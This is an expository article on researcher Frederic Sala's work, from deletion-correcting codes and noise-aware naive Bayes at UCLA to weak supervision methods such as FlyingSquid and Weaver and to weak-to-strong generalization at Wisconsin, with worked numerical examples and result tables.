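# Frederic Sala: career and research, from information theory at UCLA to UW–Madison and Snorkel AI

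## From error-correcting codes to machine learning at UCLA

Frederic Sala is a machine learning researcher who works mainly on the data that AI systems learn from. He is an assistant professor of computer sciences at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where he leads the Sprocket Lab, and chief scientist at the data company Snorkel AI, according to his speaker biography in UMass CICS's *Fred Sala; Data at the AI Frontier*. He earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at the University of Michigan and a doctorate in the same subject at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He completed the doctorate in December 2016, according to a biography published by KDnuggets, and then held a postdoctoral position in computer science at Stanford. He moved to Madison in the fall of 2020, and by May 2021 he was also a research scientist at Snorkel, according to Snorkel AI's *Applying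 Information Theory to ML With Fred Sala* (2021).

Machine learning programs learn from examples. In the simplest case, each example has a label, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. A classifier is a program that assigns labels to new examples based on their features, which are measurable properties such as whether an email contains the word "prize". Noise is random corruption of the labels or features. For example, someone might mark a genuine email as spam, or a memory chip might return a 0 where the computer had stored a 1.

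An error-correcting code adds redundant bits to data so that a computer can detect and repair errors. The simplest one stores every bit three times and takes the majority value when reading the data. Lara Dolecek, the UCLA professor with whom Sala wrote much of his early work, used it as an example in a 2014 tutorial at the Flash Memory Summit. If a memory flips 1% of its bits, the majority is wrong only when at least two of the three copies flip, which happens with probability 0.01³ + 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, or about 0.03%. Errors become about 33 times rarer, but the data takes up three times the space. Much of coding theory is a search for better trade-offs between error rate and space.

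### Michigan and the UCLA doctorate

Information theory studies how to communicate, store and compress data and how to protect it from noise. Sala came to it through a statue of its founder, Claude Shannon, which he used to pass on his way into Michigan's electrical engineering building. "The first fifty times I didn't pay any attention to it," he told UW-Madison Computer Sciences in a 2021 interview. Then he looked up Shannon's biography and went on to work on information theory in graduate school.

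His homepage, *Frederic Sala*, lists two UCLA groups he worked with. One was the Laboratory for Robust Information Systems (LORIS) in electrical engineering, which also included Dolecek and Ryan Gabrys, another frequent co-author. The other was StarAI, Guy Van den Broeck's artificial intelligence lab. UCLA StarAI Lab's *Current Members* lists Sala as a former postdoc, so he spent at least part of his time there after his doctorate.

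Sala's dissertation, *Algorithms and Coding Techniques for Reliable Data Management and Storage* (2016), won the electrical engineering department's outstanding doctoral dissertation award. The department had already honored his master's thesis, and the engineering school had given him its Edward K. Rice award for outstanding master's students. He also held a National Science Foundation Graduate Research Fellowship and a UCLA Dissertation Year Fellowship, and was a finalist for a Qualcomm fellowship. His papers from those years, as listed in a bibliographic database, cover flash memory, file synchronization, codes for lost and inserted symbols, and, from 2016, machine learning.

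### Cells that fail unevenly

Flash memory, the storage in phones and solid-state drives, holds data as electric charge. Each cell traps electrons, and their number encodes the data (Gabrys and Dolecek, 2013, *Coding for Unreliable Flash Memory Cells*). A cell that stores three bits must distinguish eight levels of charge, so a small drift in charge can change the stored value.

A code that treats all cells alike implicitly assumes that errors are equally likely in each. Gabrys, Sala and Dolecek (2014), in a paper also titled *Coding for Unreliable Flash Memory Cells*, analyzed errors from a three-bit device and found that its cells fell broadly into two groups, reliable and unreliable, with errors much more likely in the unreliable group. Their scheme programs the unreliable cells only in a limited capacity. Such unevenness became a theme of *Channel Coding Methods for Non-Volatile Memories*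 (Dolecek and Sala, 2016), a monograph on the family of memories that keep data without power. Sala returned to the idea of unequal protection in his first work on classifiers.

### Deletions

Flipping the first bit of 01010101 gives 11010101, which is wrong in only one place. Deleting that bit instead gives 1010101, which differs from the original in all seven of its positions because every later bit has moved up by one. The receiver can detect that a bit is missing but not where it was. The ambiguity grows quickly with a second deletion. If 010100 loses its second and fourth bits, the receiver gets 0000, which could have come from any of 22 six-bit strings. The same problem occurs in file synchronization, where insertions and deletions make two copies of a document differ.

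A good solution for a single deletion has existed since the 1960s. *Explicit two-deletion codes with redundancy matching the existential bound* (Guruswami and Håstad, 2020) clearly explains this solution, the Varshamov–Tenengolts code. The code allows only strings in which the positions of the 1s add up to a multiple of n + 1, where n is the string's length. For n = 4, these are 0000, 1001, 0110 and 1111. If 101 arrives, putting one bit back gives five candidates, 1010, 1001, 0101, 1101 and 1011, whose position sums are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Only 1001 has a sum divisible by 5, so it must be the string that was sent. The rule adds about log₂ n redundant bits, close to the theoretical minimum.

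Correcting two deletions was far harder, and for decades attempts to patch the Varshamov–Tenengolts rule with extra checks failed. Before Gabrys and Sala's *Codes Correcting Two Deletions* (2017), the best efficient method, from Brakensiek and colleagues, needed at least 128 log₂ n redundant bits, while the known lower bound was about 2 log₂ n. A counting argument showed that codes with about 4 log₂ n redundant bits exist, but finding and using them required a computer search and a lookup table, which is impractical for long strings.

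Both teams turned deletions into substitutions by choosing a short marker pattern, such as 00, and cutting the string wherever it occurs. The string 011000101100 then yields the pieces 011, nothing, 1011 and nothing. The first empty piece arises because two occurrences of 00 overlap. If the string loses its first bit and one bit of the third piece, the pieces become 11, nothing, 101 and nothing. There are still four pieces in the same order, and a standard code for two substitution errors can repair the two that changed.

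This method fails if a deletion destroys or creates a marker, because the pieces no longer line up. Brakensiek and colleagues guarded against this by applying the method to all 64 six-bit patterns, using roughly 2 log₂ n redundant bits for each. Gabrys and Sala used only four markers, 0000, 1111, 11011 and 110011. They added short counts, such as the number of 0s modulo 7, which help the decoder identify the kind of deletion, and proved that the original string is always recoverable. After a further refinement, the total redundancy was about 8 log₂ n bits. For a string of about a million bits, the leading terms are 2,560 redundant bits for the older method, 160 for theirs and 40 for the lower bound.

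Gabrys and Sala's record was later beaten. Guruswami and Håstad mention another construction at about 7 log₂ n, and their own reached 4 log₂ n in 2020. In September 2026, En Gad proved in *Polynomially larger deletion codes by linear hashing of substring counts* that codes with about 3 log₂ n exist, the first improvement in the leading term of the general existence bound since 1965. Gabrys and Sala's construction was a large gain in efficiency that built on an approach others had started, and the question it addressed remains open.

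### Protecting the decision

All these codes are designed to return data exactly as it was stored. In *Don't Fear the Bit Flips* (2017), Sala and his co-authors dropped that requirement for the features that a classifier reads. Many flipped features don't change the classifier's answer, so they set out to use redundancy only where it protects the answer. The co-authors were Dolecek, Van den Broeck and Shahroze Kabir, a master's student whom the two professors advised jointly. Sala and Dolecek had taken part in a similar project on linear regression the year before.

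The classifier is naive Bayes, one of the oldest and simplest. It chooses between two classes, 0 and 1, by adding up evidence:

score(x) = log [p(C=0) / p(C=1)] + Σᵢ log [p(xᵢ | C=0) / p(xᵢ | C=1)]

A positive score means class 0, and a negative score means class 1. "Naive" refers to the assumption that the features are independent within each class, which is why their evidence adds up. Training uses clean data, and noise then flips each binary feature i independently with probability εᵢ.

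The authors then define the same classification probability (SCP), the chance that the clean input X and the noisy input X′ get the same classification c:

SCP = Pr[c(X) = c(X′)]

SCP measures whether a classifier gives the same answer with and without noise, so a classifier can have a perfect SCP even when its answers are wrong.

For protection they use repetition. With a 10% flip rate, two extra copies of a feature bring its error rate down to 2.8%, and four extra copies to 0.86%. Suppose there are two features, two equally likely classes and four redundant bits to spend. The paper works through two such classifiers:

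| Use of the four redundant bits | SCP when one feature decides | SCP when both features matter |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Two bits for each feature | 0.963 | 0.964 |
| All four on the first feature | 0.991 | 0.946 |
| All four on the second feature | 0.900 | 0.946 |

In the classifier where one feature determines the outcome, the first feature is 0 with probability 0.90 in class 0 and 0.10 in class 1. For the second feature, the probabilities are 0.89 and 0.11. The second feature is nearly as informative as the first, but it never affects the outcome because the first narrowly outweighs it whenever they disagree. SCP is therefore the probability that the first feature survives, and using bits on the second does not increase it.

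The other classifier has probabilities of 0.80 and 0.81 in class 0, and 0.30 for both features in class 1. Here a 1 is stronger evidence for class 1 than a 0 is for class 0, so the classifier outputs class 0 only if both features are 0. Without protection, the input 00 keeps its class with probability 0.81, the inputs 01 and 10 with probability 0.91 each, and 11 with probability 0.99, for an average of 0.905. Corrupting either feature can now change the output, so even perfect protection of one would limit SCP to 0.95, because the other would still flip a tenth of the time. Sharing protection equally gives the highest SCP, even though the second feature carries slightly more information about the class, because the only thing that matters for protection is how often corrupting a feature changes the output.

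(The equal-sharing entries in the paper look slightly too low. Its own formula for majority voting gives about 0.972 for both classifiers, which leaves the ranking as it was.)

The paper also proves that, for a given input, reducing noise can lower SCP. For example, a filter may classify a message as spam even though one feature points the other way. If noise flips that feature, the spam score rises, and the classification can then survive a flip in another feature that would otherwise have reversed it. Reducing noise in the first feature makes this protective flip less likely.

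With many features nobody can check every pattern of flips, since n features have 2ⁿ of them. The paper gets around this with a generating function, a polynomial-like expression that packs a long list of probabilities into one formula:

G(z) = Πᵢ [(1 − εᵢ) + εᵢ z^Dᵢ]

Here Dᵢ is the amount by which flipping feature i moves the score. In the expanded product, each exponent is a possible total shift and its coefficient is the probability of that shift. SCP is the sum of the coefficients whose shifts leave the sign of the score unchanged. Rounding the Dᵢ to a fixed number of values lets a computer expand G quickly. A greedy procedure then adds redundancy two copies at a time, always to the feature that raises the estimated SCP most.

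On real data the gains were moderate. The authors set a flip rate of 20% and compared their allocation with equal shares, using an average budget of two extra copies per feature. On a dataset of congressional votes, used to tell Democrats from Republicans, their allocation lowered the chance of a changed answer from 5.6% to 4.1%. On movie reviews, it lowered the chance from 12.6% to 10.2% when the features varied in informativeness, and from 10.1% to 8.7% when they were similarly informative. At ten times the budget, equal shares produced 2.8 times as many changed answers on the mixed set, but both methods changed the answer in fewer than one in 100,000 cases. The method is most useful when redundancy is scarce. On NLTCS, a survey dataset with 15 features, the authors tested budgets too small for equal shares, and the largest of these reduced changed answers from 2.18% with no protection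 to 0.37%.

These results hold for naive Bayes with two classes, binary features and independent flips at known rates. The calculation relies on a score that is a plain sum over the inputs. Neural networks do not compute their scores this way, so the result is more useful as a demonstration of the principle than as a tool for current systems.

### His account of the change of field

Sala has described this work as his way into machine learning. He told UW-Madison Computer Sciences that while trying to keep every kind of noise out of stored data, he realized that much of the data "is noisy to start with", and that it might be fine to ignore some of the noise. Machine learning dealt with noisy data all the time. He was left asking whether to protect against noise "only sometimes, and how do we know when it matters".

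Sala told the story much the same way in the Snorkel AI interview, which the company lightly edited. He added that people already expect their models to tolerate some noise, so removing harmless errors wastes bandwidth. He also recalled telling Christopher Ré, a Stanford computer scientist, about some of his own work that involved a generating function. Ré "immediately understood that very esoteric problem", and Sala chose Ré's lab for his postdoc.

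## Weak supervision at Stanford: judging noisy labels without correct answers

Sala told Snorkel AI that Ré's group attracted him partly because its members came from fields as far apart as mechanical engineering, mathematics and music performance, and he wanted to work with people who approached problems differently. He was at Stanford by October 2018, when a paper giving that affiliation appeared.

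The group was already working on weak supervision, which trains a model on labels combined from several cheap, error-prone sources instead of labels made by hand. Ré and his then doctoral student Alexander Ratner had noticed that even companies like Google and Microsoft struggled to get enough hand-labeled data, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Spin-Out Snorkel AI Solves a Major Data Problem* (2020). In 2016, the year Sala finished his doctorate, they and three colleagues published a method called data programming. Snorkel is the software they built around it. Its early users included the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which applied it to medical records, according to Stanford DAWN's *Snorkel and The Dawn of Weakly Supervised Machine Learning*.

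So Sala joined a project whose basic design already existed. He mostly contributed statistical theory and methods based on it. This work addressed when a source's accuracy can be worked out without any correct answers, how much unlabeled data that takes, and what to do when sources make the same mistakes.

### From rules to a trained model

The process starts with labeling functions, which are short programs or rules that each vote on an example's label or abstain. For email, one might vote "spam" if the word "prize" appears, and another might vote "not spam" if the sender is in the address book. An expert can often write such rules faster than they can label thousands of examples.

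Abstaining matters because many rules are informative in only one direction. Someone searching TV news for interviews with Bernie Sanders can look for his name in the captions. Finding it is a strong sign of an interview, but its absence means little, since people rarely repeat a guest's name after introducing him. This example comes from *Fast and Three-rious* (2020), by Daniel Fu, Mayee Chen, Sala, Ré and two others. When they replaced abstentions with random votes, performance fell by 25.6 points.

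Next, a statistical model called the label model estimates how accurate each source is and combines the sources' votes into a probability for each label. A final model, usually a neural network, then trains on the raw data with these probabilities as its labels. It can outperform the rules because it has access to the raw data. In one of Fu and colleagues' tasks, the rules found commercials by simple cues such as the black frames around them, while the network also picked up subtler visual features.

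### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The label model has to grade its sources without an answer key. Suppose three labeling functions vote on every email, with +1 for spam and −1 for genuine. Let vᵢ be the vote of source i and Y the true label, which nobody has checked. The product vᵢY is +1 when the source is right and −1 when it is wrong. Its average is therefore the share of correct votes minus the share of wrong ones:

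aᵢ = E[vᵢY]

A source that is right 90% of the time has a = 0.8, and one that guesses at random has a = 0. Nobody can compute aᵢ directly, because Y is unknown. But Y² is always 1, so v₁v₂ is the same as (v₁Y)(v₂Y). If the sources err independently, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

M₁₂ = E[v₁v₂] = a₁ × a₂

M₁₂ needs no labels. It is the share of emails on which the two sources agree minus the share on which they disagree. The other two pairs give M₁₃ = a₁a₃ and M₂₃ = a₂a₃, and dividing cancels everything except the first source:

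|a₁| = √(M₁₂ × M₁₃ / M₂₃)

For example, suppose sources 1 and 2 agree on 74% of emails, 1 and 3 on 70%, and 2 and 3 on 65%. Then M₁₂ = 0.48, M₁₃ = 0.40 and M₂₃ = 0.30. The formula gives a₁ = √0.64 = 0.8, and the matching formulas for the other two sources give a₂ = 0.6 and a₃ = 0.5, so the sources are right 90%, 80% and 75% of the time.

These accuracies determine how much each vote counts. If half of all email is spam, a "spam" vote from source 1 alone makes the odds of spam 9 to 1. For the other two sources, the odds are 4 to 1 and 3 to 1. When source 1 votes "spam" and the other two disagree, the odds are 9 to 12 (4 × 3), or a 43% chance of spam. This is the naive Bayes calculation from Sala's UCLA work, with sources in place of features. With these accuracies, the weighted vote always picks the same label as a simple majority, and the weights affect only the confidence. If source 1 were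 right 95% of the time, its vote would outweigh the other two combined.

Fu and colleagues make three assumptions. The first is that sources are better than random on average. Without it, three good sources would look the same as three sources that are wrong as often as the good ones are right, because the formula gives only the size of each a, not its sign. The second is that each source is equally accurate on both classes. If three sources each recognized 95% of spam but only 65% of genuine email, their average accuracy would be 80%, but the formula would give about 84%. The third assumption, that sources make errors independently, causes the most trouble in practice.

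Others had used triplets before. Fu and colleagues credit 2013 work on grading crowd workers, which is equivalent to theirs in the basic case, and a more general method from 2014. Their system, FlyingSquid, added support for abstentions, for known links between sources and for sequences such as video. They also proved a bound on the estimation error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of unlabeled examples. Sources that barely beat guessing are very hard to grade, because the bound has the fifth power of the weakest source's a in its denominator. Halving that a makes the bound 32 times larger.

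Speed was the main practical gain. Earlier label models adjusted their estimates in many small steps, while FlyingSquid needs only averages and a formula. On the commercials task, it cut the label model's training time from 266 seconds to 0.07. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) explained in *Towards Interactive Weak Supervision with FlyingSquid* that users could then change a rule and see the effect almost at once, at least in tasks where the label model was good enough without a final network.

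Gains in quality varied by task. The team measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 that drops with both missed cases and false alarms. When the task was to find married couples in news articles, FlyingSquid's labels led to an F1 of 49.6, compared with 44.7 for data programming and 19.3 for majority vote. When the task was to judge the sentiment of comments about the weather, FlyingSquid scored 88.9 and both alternatives scored 87.3.

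### When sources share mistakes

Suppose sources 2 and 3 in the email example rely on the same outdated word list. They are still right 80% and 75% of the time, but they are now both wrong on 12.5% of emails, compared with 5% if they were independent. Because they agree more often, M₂₃ rises from 0.30 to 0.60. The formula now gives about 0.57, 0.85 and 0.71, or accuracies of 78%, 92% and 85%, so source 1, which is actually the most accurate, gets the lowest estimate.

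The combined labels get worse too. When sources 2 and 3 outvote source 1, the label model now assigns a 95% probability to their label, but source 1 is right in five out of eight such cases. With only three sources, the problem can't be detected from the votes, because three accuracies can fit three agreement rates exactly.

Sala and his colleagues were already working on this problem before FlyingSquid. In the original version of data programming, users had to list the links between sources by hand, according to *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022). A 2017 method from Ré's group found links automatically, and *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models* (Varma, Sala and colleagues, 2019) improved on it. Sala shared first authorship with Paroma Varma, another member of Ré's group.

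The difficulty is that two good sources agree often simply because both track the truth. To separate this from shared errors, the authors took the covariance matrix Σ, which records how each pair of votes varies together, and inverted it. The inverse has two parts:

Σ⁻¹ = K − zzᵀ

Off the diagonal, K is zero except for pairs of sources with a direct link. The other part comes from the hidden true label and affects every pair, but it has a simple form: each source has one number zᵢ, and the entry for each pair is the product zᵢzⱼ. Robust principal component analysis can separate a matrix of mostly zeros from one with this simple form, and the non-zero off-diagonal entries of K then show which sources are linked.

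In classifying bone tumors in X-rays, the method found two groups of three linked rules each among 17 rules. One group used the sharpness of the tumor's edge, and the other its shape. Accounting for these links raised F1 from 67.3 to 72.0. The paper's guarantee of a unique solution requires at least 41 sources even in the easiest case, but the four real tasks had between 3 and 33, so the evidence that the method works on such tasks is experimental.

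*Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision* (Ratner, Hancock and colleagues, 2018), which Sala co-authored, uses the same equation. If the user already knows which sources are linked, each zero in K gives a product zᵢzⱼ, and the accuracies can be computed much as they are from triplets. The paper applies this to sources that answer different questions. One rule may separate people from organizations, while another separates doctors from lawyers. Since every doctor is a person, the two rules can still agree or disagree, which provides extra evidence about both. The method also allows for sources that are more accurate on one class than another. Across three tasks, final models trained this way averaged 71.8% accuracy, compared with 67.7% when data programming handled each question separately and 65.0% with majority vote.

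Video made the problem harder because captions may describe a whole scene while an image detector judges single frames, and neighboring frames usually have the same label. Sala told Snorkel AI that none of the group's existing methods could scale to video until they realized they could do "all kinds of crazy theoretical work" to make it possible. *Multi-Resolution Weak Supervision for Sequential Data* (Sala, Varma and colleagues, 2019) models frames, short windows and scenes together. It limits the number of unknowns by assuming that each labeling rule is equally accurate wherever it applies.

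Their system reached an F1 of 92.0 at finding Sanders interviews, which made up about 3% of the material. Majority vote scored 58.0, and data programming, which ignored the links between frames, scored 8.7. As in the email example, weights learned under a false assumption of independence can be worse than no weights. Their system had no clear advantage at detecting a heart valve defect in MRI videos, where it scored 53.8 and data programming scored 53.2, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

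Sala also worked at Stanford on embeddings, which represent items as points in space so that a model can use the relationships between them. Hyperbolic space suits embeddings of hierarchies because its volume grows exponentially with distance from the center, as the number of branches in a tree does. Sala lists two such papers on his homepage, one from 2019 on combining spaces of different curvature and one from 2020 on representing networks of facts in few dimensions.

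### The case for a few hand labels

All these methods try to avoid hand labeling, but a small amount of it may be enough. In *Weaker Than You Think* (2023), Dawei Zhu and colleagues showed that on many standard benchmarks, training on 50 correct labels could match or beat certain weak supervision methods. Users of weak supervision typically need about that many correct labels anyway to tune and check their models.

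Sala and his co-authors responded in *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025). They trained one set of models only on hand labels and another on weak labels. In the main comparison, they then trained the second set further on the same hand labels. The crossover point is the number of hand labels at which the first set performs as well as the second.

On the older benchmarks they confirmed Zhu's finding: in four out of six, hand labels caught up with weak supervision at fewer than 200 labels. They argued that these tasks were unusually easy, with few classes and little need for expertise, so they tested harder ones. Catching up took more than 1,000 hand labels for bank customers' questions in 77 categories and for product reviews in 31 categories. On a set of unfair contract terms, for which a law student wrote the rules, hand labels had not caught up when all 200 were used.

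The quality of the rules also mattered. On a task about how chemicals interact with proteins, the team consulted a neuroscience doctoral student and revised the existing rules, for example to account for how far apart the chemical and protein names were in the text. This moved the crossover point for F1 from about 800 labels to about 1,600. Rules can also be reused across languages. The team translated Chinese and Japanese voice-assistant requests into English, applied the English rules, and got crossovers above 1,000 labels.

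This answers the objection that weak supervision is pointless, but not a weaker version of it. At half a minute per label, 1,000 labels take about eight hours, which is affordable for banking questions but expensive for contracts that only a lawyer can judge. Writing the rules also takes work. The banking task has 209 of them, and their writers looked at 250 labeled examples that aren't included in the crossover count. The final models were versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, and the crossover points may be different for current models.

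The same paper has an awkward result for the label models. The team compared four ways of combining votes, including Dawid–Skene, a method from 1979 for estimating annotators' error rates. In each case they continued training on the number of hand labels shown:

| Method of combining votes | Contract terms, 200 hand labels (F1) | Chemicals and proteins, 100 (accuracy) | Voice requests, 127 (accuracy) |
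|---|---|---|---|
| No weak labels | 0.347 | 0.504 | 0.753 |
| Majority vote | 0.582 | 0.625 | 0.811 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.572 | 0.610 | 0.797 |
| Snorkel | 0.557 | 0.617 | 0.811 |
| FlyingSquid | 0.352 | 0.606 | 0.751 |

Majority vote was best or tied for best in all three, and FlyingSquid added almost nothing in two of them. Most of the benefit came from having the rules at all, and little from the weighting methods that Sala's Stanford papers studied. Weighting should matter more when sources differ widely in accuracy, as they do in a more recent application.

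### Checking the answers of language models

A language model that answers a hard question 100 times will often be right at least once, but someone or something has to pick out the right answer. Other language models can judge the answers, as can reward models, which are trained to score them, but both make many mistakes. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, including Mayee Chen, Sala and Ré, treat this as a weak supervision problem. Each candidate answer is an example, its label is "correct" or "incorrect", and each judge or reward model is a source that votes on the label.

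Their system, Weaver, uses correct answers for 1% of the questions, typically five to ten, to estimate how often the model is right. It turns the checkers' scores into yes-or-no votes, discards the least useful checkers, and estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often pairs of them agree. Unlike the basic triplet formula, Weaver estimates each checker's accuracy separately for correct and incorrect answers. It then selects the answer most likely to be correct.

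In tests on four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, Weaver used 33 checkers to choose among 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The first answer was right 68.4% of the time on average, and the most common answer 72.2%. Weaver's choice was right 87.7% of the time, while a perfect checker would have reached 91.9%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 86.7% with a single answer.

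When the researchers learned the checkers' weights directly from the labeled 1%, accuracy was about 20% lower on average than when they used all the correct answers. Weaver also requires a lot of computation, since dozens of large models must read every candidate answer. The researchers therefore trained a small model of 400 million parameters to imitate the combined score. It kept about 98% of the accuracy and cut the computation needed for checking by up to 99.97%.

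Weaver assumes that checkers make errors independently of one another, given whether an answer is correct, but language models tend to fail on the same hard questions. Each additional checker helped less than the one before, which the Weaver paper attributes to these shared biases. Weaver also performed poorly on a set of very difficult competition problems, where few of the candidate answers were correct.

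## The Wisconsin lab: students, cheaper labels and weak-to-strong generalization

Sala arrived in Madison in the middle of fall 2020 without having seen the campus, because the Covid-19 pandemic had ruled out the usual visits. He told UW-Madison Computer Sciences that people depend on data-driven systems for everything from web searches to loans, and that everyone deserves to be confident that these systems are "reasonable, functional, and beneficial". In his view, the basic explanation of why a method works often doesn't fit the conditions people use it in, for example when they have few labels but know something else about the data.

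Sala told Snorkel AI that academia gave him more freedom to choose problems than industry would, though he thought everyone had to find their own trade-off between freedom and influence. He most enjoyed working with students who could not yet do research independently and watching them develop. He also compared starting a lab to founding a company.

In 2024 Sala and his group won a Young Faculty Award from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Sala writes on his homepage that students chose him as professor of the year in 2025.

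### The people in the Sprocket Lab

Much of the lab's work is about using fewer labels or less computing. Changho Shin, who had studied psychology as well as computer science, led its work on extending weak supervision and later on weak-to-strong generalization. He finished his doctorate under Sala and became a postdoc at Princeton, according to Snorkel AI's profile page, *Changho Shin*.

Harit Vishwakarma, whom Sala and Ramya Korlakai Vinayak co-advised, studied models that label their own training data. A common approach accepts a model's label whenever its confidence passes a fixed threshold, but models are often overconfident, so many wrong labels get through. In 2025 Vishwakarma and his co-authors proposed learning the confidence scores and thresholds instead, with a setting for how much error to allow. He has completed his doctorate, and his next step was a postdoc at Oxford, according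 to Snorkel AI's *Harit Vishwakarma*.

Dyah Adila, another of Sala's doctoral students, works on adapting language models efficiently and making them more robust. Adila was looking for industry jobs starting in 2026. Tzu-Heng Huang, also a doctoral student in the lab, led the work on Alchemist, a system that labels data automatically.

Two other frequent co-authors are Nicholas Roberts, who has worked on automating weak supervision, and Sonia Cromp, who has worked on language models that generate tables of data. Aws Albarghouthi, like Vinayak, is one of Sala's main collaborators at Wisconsin. The joint papers by Albarghouthi and Sala listed in ML Anthology's *Sala, Frederic* range from a 2022 benchmark for automated weak supervision to a 2025 study of how reinforcement learning affects mathematical reasoning in language models.

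### Beyond fixed categories

The Stanford methods mostly dealt with labels from a short list, such as "spam" and "not spam". In 2021 Sala told Snorkel AI that he wanted to make weak supervision work for regression, where the label is a number. *Universalizing Weak Supervision* (2022), by Shin, Sala and three others, went further and covered labels such as rankings, trees and graphs.

The obstacle is that the label model estimates accuracy by multiplying votes, and nobody can multiply two rankings. But it is possible to measure how far apart they are. Sala, in *Overcoming Machine Learning's Data Bottlenecks*, explained that distance can take over the role of multiplication. For votes of +1 and −1, the two are equivalent:

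vᵢY = 1 − (vᵢ − Y)² / 2

A source's accuracy is then how close its votes are, on average, to the true label. Distance can also replace majority vote, which fails when every source gives a different answer. Suppose three sources rank the same items as ABC, ACB and BAC. If distance is the number of pairs in opposite order, ABC is at distance 1 from each of the other two rankings, for a total of 2. Each of the others has a total of 3, so ABC is the best compromise, although only one source voted for it. Estimating the accuracies is harder than finding this compromise, and Sala warns in his slides that extending the triplet approach directly requires strong assumptions.

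Someone still has to provide the sources. Alchemist (Huang, Sala and two others, 2024) has a large language model write programs that do the labeling. If the model labeled every example itself, the cost would grow with the size of the dataset. Suppose it costs one cent to have a model label an email and two cents to have it write a program. Labeling 10,000 emails directly costs $100, while ten programs cost 20 cents and then run on an ordinary computer for almost nothing. The "500x cheaper" in the paper's title is a comparison with language models as annotators, not with human annotators, and any such ratio depends on how many examples there are to label.

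### Learning from a weaker model

A final model that outperforms the rules that labeled its data is an example of weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Related methods date back to the 1960s. Interest grew in 2023, when Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had smaller language models supervise larger ones to study how people might supervise AI systems far more capable than themselves.

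*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) attributes weak-to-strong generalization to a property of the data called overlap density, the share of examples that contain both a pattern the weak model can learn and a harder one that only the strong model can learn.

Suppose a simple spam filter labels 1,000 emails by looking at individual words. A stronger model can also work out whether the links in an email lead where they claim to. In 400 emails only the words are informative, in 300 only the links are, and in 300 both are, so the overlap density is 30%. If the filter is wrong on 10% of the emails with informative words and guesses on the rest, it produces these labels:

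| Informative patterns | Emails | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only (easy-only) | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| Words and links (overlapping) | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| Links only (hard-only) | 300 | 150 | 150 |

The filter labels 780 emails correctly. Its labels for the hard-only emails are random, so the strong model can learn about links only from the overlapping emails. In those, the links match the filter's label nine times out of ten, even though the filter doesn't use links. The strong model can learn this pattern and apply it to emails where links are the only clue. If its error rate on those also drops to 10%, it labels 900 emails correctly.

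### What the theorem assumes

The paper's main theorem builds on a framework by Hunter Lang and colleagues that treats similar examples, such as paraphrases of the same text, as neighbors. One assumption is that the strong model is robust, meaning it mostly gives neighbors the same label. Another is that correctly labeled overlapping examples have many neighbors among the hard-only examples that the weak model got wrong. A number c measures this. If c = 0.9, any 80% of the correctly labeled overlapping examples must have neighbors that make up at least 72% of those mistakes.

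Let ε be the weak model's error rate on hard-only examples, and d the share of these examples on which the two models disagree. Let r be the rate at which the strong model departs from the weak labels on correctly labeled overlapping examples, plus the share of those examples where it isn't robust. Then:

strong model's error on hard-only examples ≤ d + ε − 2cε(1 − r)

For example, if ε = 40%, d = 35%, r = 5% and c = 0.9, the strong model is wrong on at most 6.6% of hard-only examples. If c is only 0.5, the limit is 37%, which is barely better than the weak model.

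The result depends heavily on the robustness assumption. A strong model that copied all the weak model's mistakes would give different labels to neighboring examples, so the assumption largely rules out copying. The overlap density doesn't appear in the formula, but the paper argues informally that it matters because the strong model needs enough overlapping examples to learn the hard pattern at all.

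### Finding the overlapping examples

In real data, nobody knows which examples contain which pattern, so Shin and colleagues estimate this in two steps. They first sort the examples by the weak model's confidence and look for a point where the scores shift. Examples below that point count as hard-only, since the weak model finds little in them that it can use. They then compare each remaining example with the hard-only ones and record its highest similarity. A second cutoff separates the overlapping examples, which resemble hard-only ones, from the easy-only examples.

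This can work because overlapping examples are more similar to hard-only examples than easy-only examples are. If each example is described by two numbers, one for the easy pattern and one for the hard pattern, an easy-only example could be (2, 0), a hard-only one (0, 2) and an overlapping one (2, 2). Multiplying matching numbers and adding the results gives a similarity of 4 between the overlapping and hard-only examples, and 0 between the easy-only and hard-only ones. Assuming normally distributed features, the authors prove a limit on how often noise reverses this order. The limit gets weaker with more noise or more dimensions. In the neural network experiments, they compared representations from the last layer, which gave clearer signals than the raw inputs.

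Once overlap is measurable, it can guide data collection. Suppose several sources offer unlabeled data and the budget allows T rounds of sampling. The authors' method samples each source once, and then repeatedly picks the one with the highest score:

score = detected overlap density + √(2 ln T / n)

Here n is the number of times the method has already sampled that source. The second term favors rarely sampled sources, in case their first samples were misleading. With two sources at densities of 0.9 and 0.1, 25 rounds and perfect detection, the method samples the better source 21 times and the other 4 times. The resulting overlap density is about 77%, compared with 50% if the rounds are split evenly. As the number of rounds grows, the average shortfall in overlap compared with always sampling the best source provably shrinks toward zero. This guarantee covers only overlap, and the link from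 overlap to higher accuracy depends on the rest of the theory.

### What the experiments found

For language models, the team used Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters as the weak model and Llama 3 with 8 billion as the strong one. They left the models themselves unchanged and trained only simple classifiers on their internal representations. The 19 datasets covered tasks such as judging sentiment and answering questions about a text. These are the average numbers of examples that the algorithm assigned to each group in four of them:

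| Dataset | Easy-only | Hard-only | Overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, positive or negative | 744 | 407 | 3,850 |
| Human preferences between AI answers (Anthropic) | 296 | 2,729 | 1,976 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 499 | 2,957 | 1,545 |
| Recognizing paraphrases among scrambled sentences (PAWS) | 1,808 | 2,529 | 663 |

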